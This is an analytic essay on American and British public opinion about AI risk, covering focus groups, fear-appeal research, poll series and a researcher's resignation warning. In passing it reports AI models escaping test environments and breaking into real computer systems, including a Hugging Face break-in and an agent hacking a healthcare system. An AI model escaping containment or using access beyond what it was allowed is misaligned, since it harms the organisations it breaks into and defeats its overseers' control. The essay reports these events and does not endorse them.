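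By August, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of it. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the effect was sizeable and that risks which had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

The break-in may not explain the whole difference between the two rounds, because they involved different sessions and Engagious made other changes to the script. It replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with one about AI being dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood. Focus groups are also small, and nobody assigned people at random to hear about Musk or about Hugging Face. Still, the explanation is believable, because a listener who distrusts Altman has no reason to accept his warning but can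 accept that his company's software broke into another firm.

In the July groups, even participants who did not worry about catastrophe supported the six policies that Engagious tested, which included government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular rules. Advocates who want only these policies may not need to convince anybody that AI could cause extinction, but those who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence probably do.

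British audiences also responded to specifics. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of opinion on AI, had people rate five policy messages from moment to moment as they listened. The most persuasive messages all named somebody responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages that offered a hopeful vision with no named actor or plan did well at first, but support for them collapsed when people thought about them. This gives some support to advocates who blame particular executives for particular decisions, although the study tested how messages persuade voters, not how those executives' employees react.

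Scientists might be better messengers than chief executives. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Advocates want the opposite effect, but the same method could in principle work for a warning. However, scientists don't agree that AI will cause extinction, though their estimates of the risk may be alarming. Kestin and Soares note that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment of humanity was 5%, and the average was 16.2%.

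A proper test of how much the messenger matters would give everyone the same warning and change only the name attached to it. The Engagious groups come closest to this for AI catastrophe, but they changed the warning as well as the name.

### What research on fear says about warnings

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, mostly about health, since the 1950s. These messages try to persuade people by describing the harm that will come to them if they don't follow the advice. Critics of AI risk advocates sometimes argue that such messages paralyse people or make them stop listening.

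The evidence mostly goes against the claim that frightening warnings backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with 27,372 participants in total. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the typical person who got the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. The paper identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

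Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that people could do something about the danger. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Fear appeals were also more effective when the recommended change was a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when it was a lasting change of habits.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) were more pessimistic in *Threatening Communication*. They reviewed only the few experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. In these, threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. The two reviews differ on whether fear works on its own, but both found that it works best when paired with something people can do.

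Warnings about AI are harder to act on than warnings about smoking. A smoker who is afraid of cancer can quit, but nobody can avoid superintelligence by changing their own habits. The most that ordinary people can do is put pressure on governments and companies, and they may reasonably doubt that it will help. Johanna's results fit this well, since people were more supportive of regulation if they thought it would be effective. A petition is at least a single, easy act. An advocate who says that extinction is nearly certain and that politicians are hopeless removes people's reason to think that acting will work, which seems to be the part of the message that helps most.

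The best-known evidence that dire warnings can backfire is about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who later ran the experiments on disruptive protest, gave 97 Berkeley students an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the terrible consequences. In another experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, and then watched a frightening video. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards, and less willing to reduce their own emissions, than those given the unjust-world ones.

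Feinberg and Willer's explanation is that the deaths of innocent children in a disaster contradict the belief that people get what they deserve, and that some people would rather doubt the disaster than give up that belief. The same reaction could apply to warnings that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since the dead would include innocent people. But two experiments with 142 people in total are limited evidence for this explanation, especially since the effect depended on the kind of reader. The finding is a better reason to test AI warnings on different kinds of people than to avoid dire warnings altogether.

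In a far larger study, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" text raised the proportion of people who said they would share information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other method. But none of the methods increased the amount of tedious work that people were willing to do to have real trees planted. Frightening material may spread widely because it is easy to share, without making people more willing to put in effort.

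Trippenbach and colleagues base part of their case against extinction messages on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, tried to repeat a classic experiment in which thinking about their own death made Americans defend their country more strongly against a critic. It found no such effect across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, with or without help from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data, but the theory is too poorly supported to explain why people prefer messages about jobs.

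### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

Most of these studies provide little information about people who are unmoved by a warning. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and had them explain their answers in their own words. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. A person could give more than one reason.

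| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Alarmism was not one of the categories, but a few people complained about the tone of the warnings. One said that "we focus too much on the doom and gloom of AI", another disliked "the fearful/pessimistic approach", and others called the danger overblown, overdramatic or a fairy tale. One person, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, implied that such warnings were false alarms, observing that "here we are 39 years later".

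Alarmism was a common reason only if one defines it broadly. Hardly anyone accused the people behind the statement of spreading panic, but many said that AI was nowhere near as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic, so they presumably thought the statement exaggerated. They objected to the claim and showed little interest in who was making it or why. The responses contained hardly any of the insults that advocates and their opponents exchange on X.

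One reader of the report suspected that the real problem was the messengers, since so many of the people who warn about AI are "nerdy white men". David Moss, who wrote the report, replied that the group's surveys showed no sign of this, and that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause. He added that an experiment could easily test whether the messenger matters.

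The statement's wording probably produced some of the disagreement. It prompted people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many did. It left out climate change, which respondents repeatedly brought up. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones. Moss suggests that comparisons with other dangers might provoke a backlash, but says the survey can't show whether they do.

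People's stated reasons for their opinions are not always the real ones, and someone who dislikes being frightened might find it more respectable to write about priorities. The answers also date from 2023, when one respondent dismissed the danger because Siri still couldn't take down a text message properly. More than a fifth of respondents gave "not yet" as a reason to disagree, and that reason is the most likely to have weakened since. Some people who rejected the statement also wanted AI to be monitored or used carefully, so campaigners who treated them only as opponents would have lost supporters for a more modest proposal.

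## Why has public worry about AI risen, and what part did the warnings play?

Americans had turned against AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that it might kill everyone. Pollsters have good evidence of how worried people are, but much weaker evidence of why. Coxon's warning and the ones that followed probably did more to draw attention to AI than to convince people that it was harmful.

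### Which way opinion has moved

Pollsters can show a trend only by asking the same question more than once, and Our World in Data describes comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI as rare. Three useful series appear in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March. Quinnipiac repeated one of the March questions in a second poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

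| Pollster | Answer | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

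Worry has risen since 2025 on two of these measures, but on Gallup's it has only returned to its 2023 level, and on Pew's it has hardly changed since 2023. The polls also offered different answers. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac didn't offer that option, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side or not answer.

In Pew's surveys, the overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found the largest recent change among young adults. In 2026, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

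Other polls from 2026 show how negative opinion is, though not whether it has changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, while 17% expected a positive one. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that by mid-October 57% called AI bad for society in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. Respondents were evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

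In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said so in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Different organisations ran the two polls, so the lower figure does not show that Americans became less worried after the September warnings.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is another example. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, with "harming the political process" in third place. But Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* mentions further down that this was the first year the survey asked about AI. AI might have been in the top ten in 2023 if Chapman had asked about it then.

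### Extinction and more familiar worries

None of the three series asks about extinction. The longest run of answers on that comes from YouGov, which asked people how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, just after the pause letter, 46% of the 20,810 adults who answered YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned. In November 2023, YouGov found 43%. A poll of 1,110 adults about a year later, with almost the same wording, found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

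By September 2026 concern had risen again, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This split is hard to explain by causes that should affect everyone. Liberals and conservatives could both read Coxon's post and hear about the same hacking incidents, but they may have trusted different people's interpretations, since President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax.

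The question is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be terrible, or "not very concerned" because it is unlikely. Asking about probability or the size of the risk avoids some of this ambiguity, but the results still depend heavily on wording.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in the American magazine *The Argument*, found that about a quarter of registered voters thought extinction was likely. Politico's September poll found far more concern, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), but it counted people who saw a "moderate" risk. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October poll of likely voters in three Midwestern states by the advocacy group Guardrails Action and the firm Data for Progress. The table lists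 these with the other polls from 2026.

| When | Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September | The Blaze | There is at least a moderate risk of AI wiping out humanity | 63% |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
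| 9–13 October | The Pulse of NH | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| October | Common Dreams | AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival | 60–65% by state |

A campaigner could accurately quote a poll figure of 73% and a sceptic one of 27%, because the questions were worded differently. "Could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim that Steven Pinker might accept, while many AI risk advocates would reject the strong claim "likely", including anyone whose p(doom) is 20%. It would also be a mistake to subtract June's 27% from September's 63% and attribute the difference to Coxon.

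In Politico's poll, 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That is surprisingly many, since hardly any AI researcher is so pessimistic. Some of the respondents who said this presumably meant only that they felt strongly about AI. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that another 15% thought the risk was very small, 7% thought there was none, and 15% couldn't say.

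When pollsters list several dangers, extinction usually comes below more familiar ones. In the October poll for ABC, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% that inequality would grow. Extinction came last of the five, at 33%. The order was similar when YouGov asked about technology in general, with 83% concerned about its effect on privacy and 79% about its effect on children's development, but only 41% about some technology ending the human race.

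Even people who fear catastrophe often worry about humans misusing AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Advocates at MIRI mainly warn about the second danger, so the public's "concern about AI" is a poor measure of how many people accept MIRI's argument.

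### 22nd out of 39

Even people who think AI will probably cause extinction seldom name it as a top issue. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their top two issues. Of those polled, 25% thought it would probably cause extinction but left it off their list, which is nearly everyone who expected extinction.

This looks absurd if people mean what they say. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. Alternatively, many respondents may never have thought about extinction by AI and may tick "likely" because the question makes it sound plausible. That would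 also explain why the answers vary so much with the wording.

Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that Americans broadly wanted strong regulation of AI but put the subject low on their list of issues. AI had begun to climb that list by the autumn of 2026. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, the pollster David Shor wrote that the importance voters give to AI had increased as much in one week as in the previous year. Shor also found that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses within five to ten years were very or somewhat likely, and that 64% said the same about AI posing a threat to humanity's survival.

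Asked where AI now ranked, Shor said 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly tied with crime. A rise in one week that equals a year's rise could still be small in absolute terms. Mowshowitz, an advocate who was pleased by the shift, still called AI's salience low and predicted that "all hell will break loose" when that changes.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, as Huamani reported. He said that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He then asked other researchers at AI labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence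 without properly understanding its mind. Fortune (2026) complained that he said much less to everyone else.

The next day he gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Axios called him a whistleblower, but his post warned about incentives and did not reveal any particular misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

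Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed him. When he did so, Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". The claim that people at Anthropic are frightened is more credible with their support, because all three still worked there, while the man who made it had just quit.

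The post had over 115 million views by the time of the Axios interview. X counts a view each time it displays a post, and many people must have seen this one several times, so some reports were wrong to treat the figure as a number of people. It is still far higher than earlier figures. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million in two days. Leike had been more senior than Coxon, and Sharma had written that "the world is in peril".

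Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to stop the development of superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Trump disagreed, but later met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

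A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and METR's president, Chris Painter. According to an enthusiastic observer whom Mowshowitz quotes, one senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The observer also said that the senators already knew a lot about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that one had brought a slide about it. Coxon may have helped draw people to the hearing, but the senators spent much of their time on the break-in.

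By December, Sanders was calling AI a national emergency. According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'*, he said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit new data centres in the midterm elections. He presented this as a message to Congress about AI in general, though the voters may have had more local reasons.

### Jobs, companies and data centres

Fear for jobs is the most obvious explanation for the wider change in mood, because it rose over the same period. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share telling Gallup that it would do so over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year. People are less worried about their own jobs, but that worry is growing too. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, puts the share of workers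 who fear that technology could make their job obsolete at 27%, up seven points from a year before. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll taken no later than ten days after Coxon's post, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too, while age and party made little difference.

Pew's results by age only partly fit this explanation. From 2024 to 2026, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points, and the share more concerned than excited rose by 16. But among people aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while concern fell from 56% to 47%. The samples for each age group are smaller, so the small rise may be chance, but overall worry about AI evidently doesn't always follow expectations about jobs. It might depend on how many years of work people have left.

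Dislike of the companies is widespread. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and CBS News has found that large majorities think the companies promote AI to gain power and to replace workers. In the three Midwestern states, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from the industry's super PACs. Guardrails Action, which wants strong regulation, commissioned that poll, but the result is consistent with the others.

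Distrust is a less convincing explanation for the recent *rise* in worry. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024. If distrust were the main cause, people should have been more negative about AI in 2023 than they are now, but they were about equally negative. Young people are again the exception, as their trust fell from 30% to 20% in a single year.

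Data centres gave this dislike a local target. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May, four months before Coxon resigned, seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them, and 48% were strongly opposed. Lichtenberg reports that three organisations tracking opinion dated the turn against data centres to February and March 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

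Most of these opponents don't seem to be thinking of extinction. Quinnipiac asked them in March about three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. But extinction wasn't one of the options, so we don't know how many would have chosen it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres as separate forms of hostility to the same thing. That seems right, though one can strengthen the other. Someone who already resents a company for building a data centre nearby will be readier to believe a researcher who says the company is risking their life.

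### Incidents, insiders and advocates

Visible incidents are a plausible explanation for the rise in worry because people can react to them without trusting anyone's forecast. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems. Three months later, hacking topped ABC's list of high risks. The focus groups that heard about the Hugging Face break-in in August had also reacted strongly to it. But there is no earlier answer to ABC's question to compare this with. Americans were worried about hackers long before AI agents did any hacking, so the share who rated hacking a high risk might have been 70% in June.

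The effect of insiders' warnings on public worry is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, because the insiders talked about the incidents. In July, after the OpenAI models had escaped, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon told Axios that many recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. Without the Hugging Face incident, his post might have done no better than Sharma's.

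The comparison between Coxon and Sharma is perhaps the most useful one. Both were safety-minded Anthropic researchers who resigned in public with a dire warning, seven months apart, and the later post drew about a hundred times as many views. The wording is unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely explanations are what had changed by the time of the later post, which followed the summer's incidents and anger about data centres, had support from colleagues still at Anthropic, and reached a new set of accounts with a reason to share it. Luck also played a part.

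The advocates' own arguments are the hardest cause to detect. Concern about extinction seems to have fallen between April 2023 and late 2024, when advocates were warning as loudly as they could, so their arguments can't have had a strong and steady effect. Experiments show that warnings change opinions slightly in the first few minutes, and most Americans have never read a long case for AI risk.

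A better version of the claim is that advocates influenced the public indirectly. They spent two decades working out why a superintelligence might be hard to control, and some of the people they convinced went to work at AI companies. Coxon and Hubinger could then state the conclusion in a sentence, with the authority of insiders. If so, asking whether advocates or insiders changed people's minds makes little sense, because some of the insiders are advocates. This explanation is plausible, but it would be very hard to test with a national poll.

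In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the late-2024 poll with almost the same wording as YouGov's, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. These results count against the idea that only people who know little about AI fear it. But the people in Quinnipiac's poll who said they knew a great deal were also four times as likely to be very excited about AI, so they may just have stronger feelings about it in general. Chapman's survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, though using a chatbot every day is different from knowing about AI.

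### Did the warning spread because it was spreading?

Lichtenberg offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the "availability cascade". The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, and each person who repeats it makes others more likely to hear it. This can happen even if the original evidence doesn't improve. In a related process, the information cascade, it can happen even to people who reason carefully.

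Suppose that AI is either dangerous or safe, that both seem equally likely at first, and that each person has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. The first two people go by their own evidence, and both announce that AI is dangerous. The third person's evidence suggests that AI is safe, but two pieces of evidence against one still leave a 60% chance of danger, so the third person sensibly agrees with the first two. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million people can end up agreeing when only the first two have contributed any information.

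The chance that the first two people are both wrong is 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if AI is safe, and the chance that they are both right is 36% (0.6 × 0.6) if it is dangerous. An onlooker with no evidence of their own should therefore raise the probability of danger from 50% to 69%, whether the crowd contains two people or 100 million. As Lichtenberg rightly says, Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make his claim any more credible than Sharma's. It doesn't make it any less credible either, because true warnings can cascade too.

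Real people are not so isolated from the evidence. They could read OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, and Hubinger has seen things at Anthropic that Coxon's other supporters have not. The views and reposts, however, do look like a cascade. Politicians may be more susceptible than voters, because a senator who stays silent while every colleague calls something terrifying has to explain the silence.

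Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the claim that Coxon was part of a bought-and-paid-for campaign also spread much as a cascade does. If critics use "cascade" as a polite word for panic, it would apply to these claims too.

### Why the dates don't settle it

Most of the rise in general negativity about AI came before September. The share answering "harm" to Quinnipiac's question rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. After Coxon's resignation it was two points lower, which is within the margin of error. Gallup's figures were in the news by July, as Semafor reported. Coxon can't have caused the earlier rise, and he doesn't appear to have added to it.

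But the order of events doesn't show that Coxon's post caused the rise in worry. Within a few weeks of the post, Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump and Sanders took opposite sides, and, according to Sanders, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. A poll taken at the end of September measured the combined effect of the post and these other events. Causation could also run the other way, because people who had become more worried over the summer would have been more likely to share the post.

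Shor's weekly jump fits Coxon's resignation better than anything else does, but even that jump concerns only how important people think AI is. It is good evidence that something in the news made AI more prominent, but we can infer little from it about which part of the news did so.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would give better evidence. If a pollster had asked a panel about extinction in June, August and late September, a rise in worry by August would point to the Hugging Face attack, and a rise only in September would point to Coxon and the events around him. The pollster could also have asked who had heard of each event, although people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with.

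The other explanations make different predictions. If fear for jobs is responsible, worry should grow fastest in occupations where employers are adopting AI, whether or not the people in them have heard of Coxon. If data centres are responsible, it should grow fastest near proposed sites. Researchers could test the cascade explanation by showing people the same resignation post with a view count of either a thousand or 100 million. A belief that rests on a cascade should also be fragile, since a little good evidence against it is enough to outweigh the judgement of the two people who started it. If one reassuring report from a trusted source returned concern to its 2024 level, that would suggest that many people had been copying each other.

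### Do people trust the ones who warn?

Almost every accusation in the argument about alarmism assumes something about how the public sees AI risk advocates. Critics say people find them hysterical, and advocates say people are grateful to hear the truth. There is little direct evidence for either claim. Pollsters have asked a good deal about company leaders. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in them and 45% had none. ABC's poll asked which party people trusted to handle AI, and 49% said neither. Neither ABC's nor CBS's report on its autumn poll gives a figure for trust in safety groups, campaigners or the scientists who have joined them.

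The poll question closest to one about alarmism comes from Russia. In early November 2026 the science site Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI getting out of human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% said they were definitely or probably justified and 31% said exaggerated. Respondents under 30 were the most sceptical, with 41% choosing "exaggerated", compared with 24% of those over 60.

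This is encouraging for advocates, but the question was only about the fear, not the people who promote it. Someone could agree that losing control of AI is a real danger and still find Yudkowsky unbearable. Russians have also heard different warnings than Americans have, and Russia has no company like Anthropic for employees to resign from.

Support for policies doesn't reveal much about trust either. In September, 77% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should slow the development of powerful systems or stop it until someone could evaluate their safety. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed building superintelligent AI at all. People could have reached these views by listening to advocates, distrusting Altman, or watching their children use a chatbot. Similarly, the two-thirds of Americans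 who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI don't necessarily disagree with his use of the word "hoax", since many of them disapprove of most things he does.

Until pollsters publish such figures, claims about the advocates' public image will rest mostly on the views of commentators, who spend far more time than most voters reading arguments about AI on X. A good poll would name university scientists, safety groups, company leaders and staff who have resigned, and ask how much people trust each to tell the truth about AI's dangers. It would also ask whether people think the warnings are exaggerated, about right or too mild.
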